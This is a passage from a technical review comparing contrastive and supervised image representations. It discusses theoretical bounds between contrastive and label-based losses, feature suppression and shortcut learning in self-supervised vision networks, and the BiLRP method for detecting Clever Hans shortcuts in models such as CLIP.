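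The shuffled baseline is also too weak for this purpose, because beating it shows only that two representations are related, which hardly anyone doubts. Two photographs with similar colours and layouts produce similar representations in almost any image network, including an untrained one. A better baseline is a pair of networks with the same architecture and random weights, since only similarity above that level can come from training. Garrido and colleagues included a random network in their comparison for a related reason, to set a lower bound on the scores they could expect.

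Low similarity scores are just as hard to interpret. A contrastive network and a masked autoencoder can arrange images very differently while both encode whether a picture contains grass. A probe trained on photographs of cows in pastures could then use the grass with either network.

In ordinary photographs, animals appear with their usual backgrounds, so networks that represent different cues can look alike. If the test images pair animals and backgrounds at random, networks that represent different cues will no longer have similar geometry, while two that both represent the background still will. Few of the comparisons above used such images, but Ciernik and colleagues found differences between datasets, which suggests that the results could change considerably.

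Supervised and contrastive networks have similar middle layers, but their last layers, which the probes use, differ substantially on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The errors that the two kinds of network share therefore can't simply come from identical final representations. More likely, both representations contain the same easy cues, arranged differently, and training on the same labelled photographs leads both classifiers to use them.

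## Theory of why the two kinds of training could agree

The comparisons so far don't explain why a network trained without labels learns features that suit the labels. A photograph of a cow has many properties a network could learn, and nothing in contrastive training identifies the ones people later ask about.

### Five things the two kinds of training share

| Shared factor | What it predicts |
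|---|---|
| The images | Networks trained on different photographs agree less, with or without labels. |
| Augmentations that preserve the class | Contrastive networks lose the properties that the augmentations change and keep the ones they leave alone. Agreement falls if the augmentations often destroy the class. |
| The architecture | Networks of the same design agree more, and partly agree even before training. |
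| Gradient descent's preference for simple features | Both kinds of network learn the same easy features early in training, whatever the loss. |
| Objectives that nearly coincide | Agreement depends on the form of the loss. Contrastive networks agree most with supervised networks whose loss resembles their own. |

These causes can all operate at once, and earlier results give evidence about some of them. Among supervised networks, changing the photographs usually reduced the agreement in errors more than changing the architecture did. The masked autoencoder's loss is very different from a contrastive loss, and its internal geometry was unusual, which is consistent with the last row. However, its training recipe also differed in other ways.

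Augmentations matter because they are the closest thing to labels in contrastive training. If one crop shows a cow's head and another its flank, training makes their representations similar, and the crops share both the class "cow" and the grass in the background. An augmentation that preserves the class usually preserves the background too, so if augmentations explain why supervised and contrastive networks agree, the networks should agree on shortcuts as much as on intended features.

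Most of the recent theory concerns the last row of the table.

### A contrastive loss and a version with labels

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compare the contrastive loss with a very similar loss that uses labels. Take N photographs and make several altered copies of each. Let z_i be the representation of one copy of photograph i and z_i′ that of another copy. Let s(a, b) be the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contrastive loss for this pair of copies is

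−log [ exp(s(z_i, z_i′)) / Σ exp(s(z_i, z_j)) ]

where the sum runs over all copies of all other photographs j. The full loss is the average over all photographs and pairs of copies. Bringing the copies together raises the numerator, and pushing away the other photographs, called negatives, lowers the denominator. SimCLR's original loss also includes the matching pair in the denominator, but Luthra and colleagues use a slightly improved version that leaves it out.

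For a photograph of a cow, the negatives include all the other photographs of cows. The negatives-only supervised contrastive loss (NSCL) uses the labels to leave these out, so its sum runs only over photographs with a different label. The formula is otherwise the same. Because the labels have no other role, NSCL stops pushing different photographs of cows apart without directly pulling them together.

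### How far apart the two losses can be

The numerators are identical, so only the denominators matter. For one copy of a cow photograph, let D be the sum over photographs of other classes and S the sum over the other cows. The contrastive denominator is D + S and the NSCL denominator is D, so the contrastive loss is larger by

log((D + S) / D) = log(1 + S/D)

A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so every term in these sums lies between 1/e and e. Suppose there are C classes with n photographs each. Per copy, S has fewer than n terms of at most e, and D has N − n terms of at least 1/e. Therefore

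S/D ≤ n·e / ((N − n)/e) = e² × n/(N − n) = e²/(C − 1)

The contrastive loss is therefore at least as large as NSCL and exceeds it by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)). This limit is about 2.13 for 2 classes, 0.60 for 10, 0.072 for 100 and 0.0074 for 1,000. The bound holds for any network, trained or not, and for any augmentations, because the derivation does not depend on either.

Whether 0.60 is a small gap depends on how much the loss can vary. A network that gives every image the same representation has a contrastive loss of log M, where M is the number of terms in the sum. The lowest loss any network can reach is about log M − 1, so the difference between a useless network and an ideal one is about 1. With two classes, the bound of 2.13 is more than twice this difference, which is too large to be informative. With ten classes, the bound still allows a gap of more than half the difference, and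 with 1,000 it allows less than 1%.

In practice, training draws the negatives from a random batch rather than the whole dataset. A batch of 1,024 photographs from 100 balanced classes contains about ten from each class, and sometimes considerably more. Luthra and colleagues also prove a version of their result for batches, with extra terms to account for this variation.

### Measurements, and the minimum of NSCL

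Luthra and colleagues trained SimCLR networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house-number digits) and mini-ImageNet (100 of ImageNet's classes). The contrastive loss stayed above the NSCL loss throughout, by no more than the bound allows. They also trained new networks on random subsets of the classes, and the gap between the two losses shrank as the number of classes grew. The gap widened slightly during training. Another contrastive method, MoCo v2, gave similar results.

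Since the bound is a theorem, staying within it is not evidence of anything about networks. A more informative experiment compared a network trained with the contrastive loss to one trained directly with NSCL. The first network's NSCL loss came fairly close to the second's. But linear probes fitted on 100 labelled images per class still showed a clear difference:

| Dataset | Classes | Trained with contrastive loss | Trained with NSCL |
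|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 72.9% | 81.3% |

The bound is about eight times smaller for 100 classes than for 10, but the differences in accuracy are 9, 12 and 8 points. Even if two losses have nearly the same value for every network, training on them can produce noticeably different networks.

Luthra and colleagues prove that NSCL is lowest when all altered copies of a photograph have the same representation, all photographs of a class have the same representation, and the C class representations are equally long and as far apart as possible. The cosine similarity between any two classes is then −1/(C − 1). The representations of two classes point in opposite directions, those of three form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. Photographs of different cows end up with the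 same representation, even though the loss doesn't directly reward their similarity, because the same position best separates each of them from the other classes.

The proof assumes that the classes are balanced, that the representation has at least C − 1 dimensions, and that the network can assign any representation to any image. Under similar assumptions, other researchers had found the same arrangement at the minimum of several ordinary supervised losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If contrastive training reached the minimum of NSCL, its representations would match those of an ideal classifier.

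Contrastive training can't be expected to produce that arrangement, in which the representation contains only the label. Luthra and colleagues point out that a loss that doesn't involve the labels cannot single out one labelling in this way. Their measurements support this, since contrastive training only modestly reduced the ratio of the spread within each class to the distance between class centres. When they counted only the spread along the line between two class centres, training reduced the ratio by about a factor of ten.

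A linear probe that separates cows from camels depends mostly on the spread along that line. Cows may vary a great deal in other directions without making the probe's task harder. Luthra and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's error in terms of both kinds of spread. For two classes and m labelled examples of each, with m at least 10, it is

14 × (spread along the line) + (28.5/m) × (total spread)

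The second term shrinks as m grows, so a contrastive network can support an accurate probe without tight clusters. The limit is loose, though. With 500 labelled examples per class, a refined version of the formula guaranteed only an error below 45% on two-class tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

The wide spread in other directions must come from properties that vary within a class, probably including the background. A supervised network at its ideal minimum would have discarded these properties, so a probe trained on new labels might recover them from a contrastive network but not from a supervised one. Shi and colleagues found this kind of difference in the experiment with paired digits and photographs.

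### The bound holds for meaningless labels too

The derivation used the size of the classes but not their content. If the CIFAR-100 images were sorted at random into 100 groups of 500 instead of by their real labels, the contrastive loss would still be within 0.072 of the NSCL loss. Luthra and colleagues state this property explicitly and present it as a strength, since the result needs no assumptions about the labels. But they also use the theorem to justify why contrastive networks learn features that reflect the classes. The theorem can't explain this by itself, because it applies equally to random groups of images.

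Suppose a network has collapsed each of CIFAR-100's classes to a single point, with the 100 points as far apart as possible. By the same formula, its contrastive loss is only about 0.007 above the lowest value any network can reach. The loss would be exactly the same if the network had collapsed 100 random groups instead, and about the same or slightly lower if it had spread all the images evenly, with no clusters. The loss is therefore almost no help in telling whether a network has clustered images by class, at random, or not at all.

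Every photograph contributes to the contrastive loss in the same way, whatever it shows, so the loss is unchanged if the representations of a cow and a truck trade places, as long as all copies of each photograph move together. If a network could give any image any representation, contrastive training would not favor putting cows near other cows. The grouping must therefore come from limits on how the network can represent images. Two photographs of cows share many pixel patterns, so the same filters respond to both, and a weight change that moves one representation usually moves the other. Strong augmentations can also make crops of two different cows look alike. An explanation of why meaningful classes emerge therefore has to include the images, the architecture, the augmentations and gradient descent.

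### Labels for the background

If the bound holds for every labelling, it also holds for labels that describe a nuisance, such as the background of a photograph. Luthra and colleagues don't discuss this case, so the following is an inference from their theorem. Suppose each photograph has one of 100 equally common backgrounds, such as pasture, beach, snow or road. The contrastive loss is then within 0.072 of an NSCL loss that uses the backgrounds as labels. The closeness of two losses is therefore no more reason to expect features for animals than features for backgrounds.

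One can also label each photograph with both its animal and its background. If there are 100 animals and each appears equally often on two backgrounds, this gives 200 classes and the bound falls to 0.036. Finer labels bring the two losses closer together. In the extreme case, every photograph is its own class, so no negatives share its label and NSCL is identical to the contrastive loss. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the labels people use over finer ones that also record the background.

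For a nuisance with only two values, such as grass or sand, the bound is 2.13 and implies nothing. The general bound depends on the size of the largest class, so it is also 2.13 if half of all photographs show grass, however many other backgrounds there are. Many of the shortcuts in planted-cue experiments have two values, including the patch in the corner of a digit, and the theorem doesn't predict whether contrastive networks will learn such shortcuts.

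### Whether the networks stay alike during training

Even when two losses have similar values, small differences between them could add up over thousands of training steps. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti therefore compared the networks themselves in a follow-up paper, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). They trained pairs of ResNet-50s, one with the contrastive loss and one with NSCL. Both networks in a pair had the same starting weights and saw the same batches with the same augmentations, so they differed only in whether the negatives included images of the same class.

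For example, Luthra and colleagues trained a pair of networks on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 passes through the data and measured the direction in which each had moved between the start and end of training. The two directions were 85.7 degrees apart in the space of weights, nearly a right angle, but 27.8 degrees apart in the space of representations. The networks had found different weights that represented the images in similar ways.

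The second angle is weaker evidence than the first. It comes from 100 images of a single class, which the researchers reduced to three dimensions and averaged. Two random directions in three dimensions are at least this close about 6% of the time. The CKA between the networks, which compares their whole tables of similarities between images, is better evidence. It stayed high for the first 1,000 passes while the weights moved apart, but fell when training went on much longer.

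The experiment also included two more familiar supervised losses, cross-entropy and supervised contrastive learning (SCL), which pulls all images of a class together. On every dataset compared, the contrastive network was most similar to the NSCL network, followed by the cross-entropy network and then the SCL network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the CKA with the contrastive network after 1,000 passes was 0.87 for NSCL and 0.043 for SCL.

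These results suggest that the form of the loss matters, since the images, architecture and augmentations were the same in every case. They also count against using NSCL to explain the agreement between contrastive networks and ordinary classifiers, because a contrastive network can closely resemble its NSCL counterpart and still differ greatly from a classifier. The supervised networks in the behavioural tests, and in most studies of representations, were trained by classification. Their loss uses labels to define the right answer, whereas NSCL uses them only to remove some of the negatives.

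The Tiny-ImageNet results also limit how similar the NSCL and SCL networks can be. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities. The contrastive network is about 30 degrees from NSCL and 87 degrees from SCL, so NSCL and SCL must be at least 58 degrees apart, and their CKA can be at most 0.53. Yet in theory both losses have the same minimum if the representation has enough dimensions. The shared minimum therefore seems to be a poor predictor of what networks learn.

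### The guarantee and its temperature

Luthra and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the representations can diverge. The limit depends on the temperature τ, a setting that divides every similarity in the loss, so that exp(s) becomes exp(s/τ). The first paper's formulas have no temperature, which is the same as setting τ = 1.

Let d_t be the distance between the two networks' tables of similarities after t training steps. With a learning rate η and batches of B photographs, each step satisfies

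d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + η/(2τ²B)) × d_t + ηΔ/(τ√B)

The first term lets existing differences grow, and the second adds a new difference because the two losses treat the negatives differently. The size of the new difference depends on

Δ = 2e^(2/τ) × (1/C + ε) / (1 − 1/C − ε)

where C is the number of classes and ε allows for batches that happen to contain unusually many images of one class. The two networks start out identical, so d is zero at first. With more classes Δ becomes smaller, and the networks should remain closer.

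The factor e^(2/τ) has the same origin as e² in the first theorem. It is the ratio between the largest and smallest possible terms in the denominator. At τ = 1 it is 7.4, at 0.5 it is about 55, and at 0.1 it is about 4.9 × 10⁸. Adding the temperature to the first theorem shows how quickly the guarantee weakens:

| Classes | Largest gap at τ = 1 | Largest gap at τ = 0.5 | Largest gap at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
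| 2 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.96 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.44 | 15.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.0074 | 0.053 | 13.1 |
| Loss range from useless to ideal | 1 | 2 | 10 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the bound is larger than the whole range of the loss even with 1,000 classes. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a network represents all the other cows as identical to the first one and everything else as its opposite. But lowering the temperature does give the other cows more weight. Suppose another cow has a similarity of 0.9 to the first one and a truck has a similarity of 0.1. The cow's term in the denominator is 2.2 times the truck's at τ = 1, 5 times at τ = 0.5 and about 3,000 times at τ = 0.1. At low temperature, one cow's term can be larger than those of a thousand trucks combined, and contrastive training mostly pushes away the images that NSCL leaves out.

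The earlier example of collapsed classes changes in the same way. Collapsing 100 classes to single points adds 0.007 to the loss at τ = 1 but about 5.4 at τ = 0.1, where the loss has a range of about 10. A low temperature therefore makes contrastive training penalize tight class clusters. This fits the measurements, in which the contrastive and NSCL networks were most alike at a temperature of 1 and less alike at 0.5 and 0.1.

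The second theorem guarantees much less agreement than the measurements show. Its bound, Δ, limits the total difference between the weights that the two losses give to the images in the denominator. For an example with 1,000 classes, batches of 512 and 99% confidence, the appendix gives Δ as about 0.01, but the formula gives at least 0.23 × e^(2/τ), which is 1.7 at τ = 1 and about 13 at τ = 0.5. The total difference can never exceed 2, so the bound excludes very little at τ = 1 and nothing at τ = 0.5. Nearly all of the 0.23 comes from the allowance for uneven batches, so adding more classes would barely lower Δ.

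The differences then compound during training. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that in large-scale training the guarantee can become too loose to be informative after the first few passes through the data. The theorem also concerns a simplified process that adjusts each similarity directly, whereas a real network adjusts shared weights, and each adjustment changes many similarities at once. The appendix bounds the difference between the simplified process and a real network, but that bound doesn't shrink as the number of classes grows.

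The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. CKA rose with the number of classes on every dataset, as the theorem suggests, but each added class also brought more images, so the cause could be the amount or variety of data. A useful control would be to train NSCL networks with random groups in place of the classes. The theorem applies to random groups too, so if it explains the agreement, these networks should be just as close to the contrastive network as those trained with the real classes.

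### Deriving a contrastive loss from a supervised one

Lee (2025), in *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives*, starts from a supervised loss and removes the labels step by step. Each class has a prototype, a point in the representation space that stands for the class. Training pulls the representation of an image towards the prototype of its own class and pushes it away from the most similar prototype of any other class:

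loss = −s(image, own prototype) + λ × s(image, nearest other prototype)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The derivation then replaces each part with something that training can compute without labels:

1. The prototype of a class becomes the average representation of all images of the class, including altered copies.
2. Without labels, nobody knows which images these are. For an image's own class, the average over all cows becomes the average over altered copies of this one cow.
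3. An upper limit on the first term is the average of −s over pairs of altered copies, so training can compare copies directly.
4. An upper limit on the second term replaces the nearest prototype with a sum of exponentials over all images. This has the same form as the denominator of a contrastive loss.

The result is close to SimCLR's loss, with the matching pair left out of the denominator, as in the version Luthra and colleagues used. The derivation requires balanced classes and augmentations that don't change the class.

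The derivation depends most on the second step, which treats copies of one cow photograph as a sample of all cows. Lee calls the average distance between the two averages the prototype representation bias. The bias would be zero if cropping and recolouring one photograph produced the same variety as photographing other cows. Lee also notes that choosing the augmentations is a kind of supervision, because people decide which changes should leave the label intact. The derivation therefore supports class-preserving augmentations most directly among the candidate causes. It supports similar objectives only to the extent that the augmentations are good substitutes for labels.

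Lee tested this by training SimCLR on ImageNet with six sets of augmentations. The standard set had both the smallest bias and the highest probe accuracy. Removing blur or colour changes, or adding rotation, noise or random cut-outs, increased the bias and lowered the accuracy. Six sets are a small sample, and the bias and accuracy are not independent, because Lee computed the bias from the trained networks' representations. A network that clusters well by class will tend to have a small bias and an accurate probe, whatever made it cluster.

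The mathematical connection is also loose in places. The fourth step adds a constant of at least log(number of classes) × τ, which is about 3.5 with 1,000 classes and τ = 0.5, the setting Lee used. The similarity that this step limits can't exceed 1. The constant doesn't affect training, but a loss so far above the original may have its minimum in a different place. The sum over all images also includes other images of cows, which the supervised loss would never push away. Lee recognises this risk and finds that an intermediate temperature works best.

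An earlier result gives an exact equivalence for the simpler case of linear models. According to Luthra and colleagues, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun showed in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Birth of Self Supervised Learning*, that certain self-supervised objectives resembling VICReg are equivalent to supervised squared-error losses for these models. The result may hold because the two kinds of training use similar information. When a linear layer predicts labels with a squared loss, the smallest error it can reach depends on the labels only through a table of which images share a label. Self-supervised training uses a similar table of which altered copies come from the same photograph.

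The equivalence supports the idea that the two objectives are similar, but they differ in which pairs of images have an entry in the table. Human labels give an entry to every pair of cows, while augmentations give one only to copies of the same cow. For self-supervised training to agree with an ordinary classifier, something else must link different cows. A linear model also can't show the preference for simple features over more complex ones that appeared in nonlinear networks.

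### Clusters that form without labels

Trained networks do form such links. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on CIFAR-100 with VICReg, measuring over the course of training how often an image was closest to the centre of its own group. When each group consisted of altered copies of one image, accuracy approached 100%, and most of the improvement came early in training. When the groups were CIFAR-100's 100 classes, accuracy on the training images improved throughout training and reached about 41%, where guessing would give 1%.

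VICReg's loss has one part that makes the representations of altered copies of an image similar, and another, called regularisation, that prevents the network from giving every image the same representation. Regularisation requires each number in the representation to vary across images and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. A linear probe for the classes kept improving after the network had learned to group the copies, which Ben-Shaul and colleagues attribute to the regularisation. This is somewhat surprising, because regularisation spreads images out.

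A possible explanation is that the network has to use many numbers to encode properties that differ between images but survive the augmentations. It probably learns the properties that are easiest to compute first, and many of these, such as fur or wheels, vary more between classes than within them. On this account, the clusters result from the images, the architecture and the biases of gradient descent as well as from the augmentations. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Ben-Shaul and colleagues' experiment with a single loss and dataset doesn't separate these causes.

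The result weakens the case that similar objectives are necessary for the two kinds of training to agree. The network trained with VICReg grouped images by class, even though VICReg doesn't compare an image with negatives. Its loss therefore has no denominator from which to remove other images of the same class, so the theorem about NSCL doesn't apply to it.

Ben-Shaul and colleagues also tested how well linear probes could learn targets with different amounts of randomness. Probes learned meaningful targets better than random ones, and the advantage grew during training. The bound on the losses is the same for both kinds of target, so it can't explain this difference.

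But "meaningful" here means only that the targets correspond to something in the images. Background labels would also be far from random, because photographs of pasture resemble one another in colour and pattern. Comparing classes with random targets therefore can't show whether a network groups images of cows by the animal or by the grass. Testing this would require fitting probes for both the animal and the grass, on images in which the two vary independently.

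## Shortcuts learned without labels

Several groups have run simpler versions of this test, replacing the animal and the grass with digits, colours or random bits. They found that when one property is enough to solve the task, contrastive training can make another almost impossible to read from the network's features.

### Matching crops by colour

A contrastive network has to identify which two crops in a batch come from the same photograph. Recognising a cow in both crops would help, but two crops of one photograph also tend to have similar colours. Crops of a pasture are mostly green, while crops of a beach are mostly yellow and blue. If every photograph in the batch has a distinctive colour histogram (a count of the pixels of each colour), the network can match crops by comparing histograms, without learning anything about shapes.

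SimCLR's random colour changes block this shortcut. One copy may become reddish and the other bluish, so their histograms no longer match, but the outlines stay the same. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2021) describes colour distribution and object class as competing features, and notes that SimCLR learns much worse representations without the colour changes.

An augmentation removes a cue only if it changes the cue differently in the two copies. Recolouring preserves the texture of grass, and a person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops. Stronger augmentations do not always solve this, because they can also destroy useful features, such as the coat colour that distinguishes two breeds of cow.

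A cue doesn't need to carry much information to be a good shortcut. If it consists of k bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, it has 2^k possible values. In a batch of n photographs, each photograph shares its value with an average of (n − 1)/2^k others. With 1,024 photographs, 5 bits leave about 32 others to tell apart, 10 bits leave about one, and 15 bits leave almost none. Each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the task equally hard. Chen and colleagues point out that the batch would soon have to be larger than the whole dataset.

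### Experiments with competing features

Chen and colleagues added such bits to real images as extra channels alongside the usual red, green and blue ones. They filled each extra channel with a single random 0 or 1 and applied the augmentations only to the colour channels, so both copies of an image had the same bits. After contrastive training on handwritten digits with a few of these bits, probes could no longer classify the digits. The same happened with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and neither larger batches nor other contrastive losses prevented it. BYOL, which doesn't compare an image with negatives, also failed in a preliminary test.

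The bits had little effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They don't help it reconstruct the digit, so it still has to learn the digit's shape. A cue that works as a shortcut in one label-free task may therefore have little effect in another.

A second experiment placed two handwritten digits on one canvas. The first was always 20 pixels wide, while the second ranged from 20 to 80. After training, the researchers fitted probes on images with a single digit. The table gives the accuracy for the small digit:

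| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% | 16.6% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% | 16.5% |

SimCLR still learned the large digit almost perfectly. The difference in size caused the problem, not the presence of several objects, since SimCLR reached about 99% in a related test after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size. Similarly, networks trained with labels relied on the colour of the larger shape in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

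However, the comparison with supervised training is uneven. The supervised network learned both digits almost perfectly, which suggests that its labels covered both. If so, its training rewarded learning the small digit, whereas SimCLR could match the copies using the large digit alone.

The third dataset has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues overlaid a handwritten digit on each ImageNet photograph, repeated in nine places, and varied how many different digit images they used. The digit can't help to tell photographs apart if they all share one image, but it nearly identifies each photograph when there are 60,000. As the number of digit images grew, SimCLR's representations became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects, while a supervised network's accuracy on the objects hardly changed. But the digits had nothing to do with the ImageNet labels, so they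 were never a shortcut for the supervised network.

Supervised networks also suppress the harder of two features that both predict the label, as Shah and colleagues found with digits and photographs of vehicles. The main difference is that the competing features in supervised training are those that predict the label, while in self-supervised training they are those that survive the augmentations and distinguish one photograph from another, many of which are irrelevant to any label.

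### Why a low loss doesn't prevent suppression

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that better optimisation does not necessarily make a contrastive network recover the lost features. They say that a network suppresses a feature if its representations have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. For example, if the representations of triangles and squares have the same distribution, no probe can tell the two shapes apart.

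With an unlimited number of negatives, the contrastive loss has two parts. The first is lowest when altered copies of a photograph have the same representation, and the second when the representations of different photographs are spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose images vary only in colour and shape, independently of each other, and the possible values of each are also spread evenly over a sphere. A network that outputs only the colour minimises both parts, and so does one that outputs only the shape, so the two networks have the same loss. Real colours are not spread so evenly, but the proof shows that a network can ignore a feature even at the lowest possible loss.

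Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 SimCLR networks with different settings on Hermann and Lampinen's images, in which colour, shape and texture can vary independently. Networks with a lower loss tended to be better for recognising colour and worse for recognising shape and texture. Similarly, among seven networks trained on photographs with digits on top, those with a lower loss tended to be better for recognising the digits and worse for recognising the objects. Because the training settings varied, these correlations don't prove that lowering the loss made recognition of the other features worse, but they do show that a low loss doesn't guarantee a representation that suits every later task.

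The temperature setting also affected which features the networks learned. At a high temperature they represented colour well and shape and texture poorly, and at a low temperature the reverse was true. A low temperature gives more weight to the negatives that most resemble the image. Once a network separates images by colour, its closest negatives are images of the same colour, which it can separate only by shape or texture.

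The reason colour then gets worse is less obvious. Robinson and colleagues prove that if every comparison is between images of the same colour, any network that minimises the loss suppresses colour. The loss spreads the red images over the whole sphere, and likewise the blue ones, so an image's position no longer reveals its colour. Choosing harder negatives, like lowering the temperature, replaces one suppressed feature with another.

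Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes every comparison harder by lowering the similarity between matching copies by ε and raising the similarity to each negative by ε. If the matching copy has a similarity of 0.9 and the closest negative 0.7, then with ε = 0.1 both become 0.8, and the network has to find another difference between the two. Training averages the ordinary and modified losses, which also encourages the network to keep the features it already uses. On the artificial images, this improved the recognition of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The gains on photographs were small, with accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rising from 80.4% to at most 81.1%.

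### Why training picks the suppressing solution

If some networks with the lowest loss keep a feature and others suppress it, something other than the loss must determine which kind training produces. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute the outcome to a preference for simple solutions. They analysed a linear network and defined the simplest solution as the one with the smallest weights.

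In their example, a picture shows a dog or a cat, which may be fluffy or not, on grass or in a forest. Each of these features has a certain variance in the input, and the representation has room for only a few of them. The theorem ranks the variances of all the features, together with a constant value of 1 for the average of the data. If the representation has p numbers, the simplest solution keeps the p highest entries in this ranking.

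Suppose a representation has three numbers, and the variance is 1 for fluffiness and 0.64 for the animal. If the background has a variance of 0.5, the three highest entries are the constant, fluffiness and the animal. If the background's variance rises to 0.8, it replaces the animal among the top three. Another solution with an equally low loss still represents the animal, but it has larger weights. Xue and colleagues trained linear networks with these variances for fluffiness and the animal, and the networks did not represent the animal when the background's variance exceeded 0.64.

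This theorem implies that a larger representation should help. With one random bit added to CIFAR-100, making the network wider raised a probe's accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. Part of the gain may instead have come from the wider network's ability to compute more complicated features.

A second theorem describes suppression that a larger representation can't prevent. It applies when almost every photograph has its own irrelevant feature, such as a unique background, and the augmentations disturb the animal slightly but leave the background intact. The solution with the smallest weights then ignores the animal, no matter how many numbers the representation has. Consistent with this, widening the representation didn't solve the problem for handwritten digits with 15 random bits. The link to practical training remains partly a conjecture, since nobody has established that gradient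 descent always finds that solution.

Xue and colleagues also found that labels can suppress features that contrastive training keeps. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes in 20 broad groups. They trained a ResNet-18 with a supervised contrastive loss that used only the broad groups. A probe's accuracy on the fine classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, because training kept pulling the fine classes within a group together. With one random bit added to the images, they compared this training with ordinary contrastive training and with a weighted sum of the two losses:

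| Training | Accuracy on 20 broad groups | Accuracy on 100 fine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, with labels for the broad groups | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Contrastive, without labels | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Both losses together | 63.9% | 35.7% |

With labels, the network kept information about the broad groups despite the random bit, but the labels did not require it to keep the differences within a group. Training without labels on the same images kept more of those differences and lost more information about the broad groups.

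### Explaining why two images look similar to a network

In these experiments the researchers knew the competing features in advance. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, instead looked for shortcuts in networks that others had trained and released. *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the team works.

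Their method, BiLRP, attributes the similarity of two images to pairs of regions. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one number in a network's output and works backwards to the pixels. At each layer, LRP divides a unit's value among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The result estimates how much each region of the image contributed to that number.

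Kauffmann and colleagues measure similarity with a dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two representations and adds up the results. LRP divides each of these numbers among the regions of its image, so the products can be divided among pairs of regions. If R_ik is the share of the kth number that comes from region i of the first image, and R′_jk is the share that comes from region j of the second, the pair contributes

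R_i1 R′_j1 + R_i2 R′_j2 + R_i3 R′_j3 + ...

For example, suppose a network represents each of two photographs of people holding fish as two numbers. In the first photograph, the face contributes 3 to the first number and the fish contributes 1 to the second. In the other photograph, the face contributes 2 to the first number and the fish contributes 1 to the second. The similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, of which the faces account for 6 and the fish for 1. This analysis doesn't need a probe, which may learn its own shortcut when trained with labels.

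BiLRP doesn't need a list of suspected cues either, but a person still has to judge whether the highlighted pairs are relevant. The highlighted regions also depend on LRP's rule for dividing contributions. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore checked the suspected shortcuts by measuring accuracy on selected or altered images.

### Annotations on X-rays

The first case was a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays that used representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. Most of the negative examples came from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection gathered between 1992 and 2015. The remaining negatives and all of the positives came from a more varied collection on GitHub.

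The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative images. It classified every NIH test image correctly, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images, or 40%. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 61%.

BiLRP attributed the similarity between positive images to text and other annotations on the X-rays, not to signs of disease. LRP applied to the classifier suggested how this produced the errors. Annotations in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. But most of the negatives were NIH images, and the negative GitHub images had different annotations, which didn't count as evidence against COVID-19.

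It is hard to say how much of this is due to PubMedCLIP. Every NIH image in the labelled training data was negative, so any representation that revealed an image's source offered a shortcut. Researchers have found similar shortcuts in X-ray models trained entirely with labels, and Kauffmann and colleagues did not test a supervised network on this task.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

They did include a supervised network in the tests on ImageNet photographs. They compared CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and a supervised network, all ResNet-50s, by fitting linear classifiers for eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish:

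| Network | Trucks | Trucks with added logo | Fish | Fish, people in picture | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Some photographs of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. BiLRP indicated that CLIP represented two such photographs as similar because of the logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. Kauffmann and colleagues then added a logo to all 400 test photographs. CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points, or 18 photographs, and 55.1% of its errors were now other kinds of truck misclassified as garbage trucks. For the other networks, that share was below 15%.

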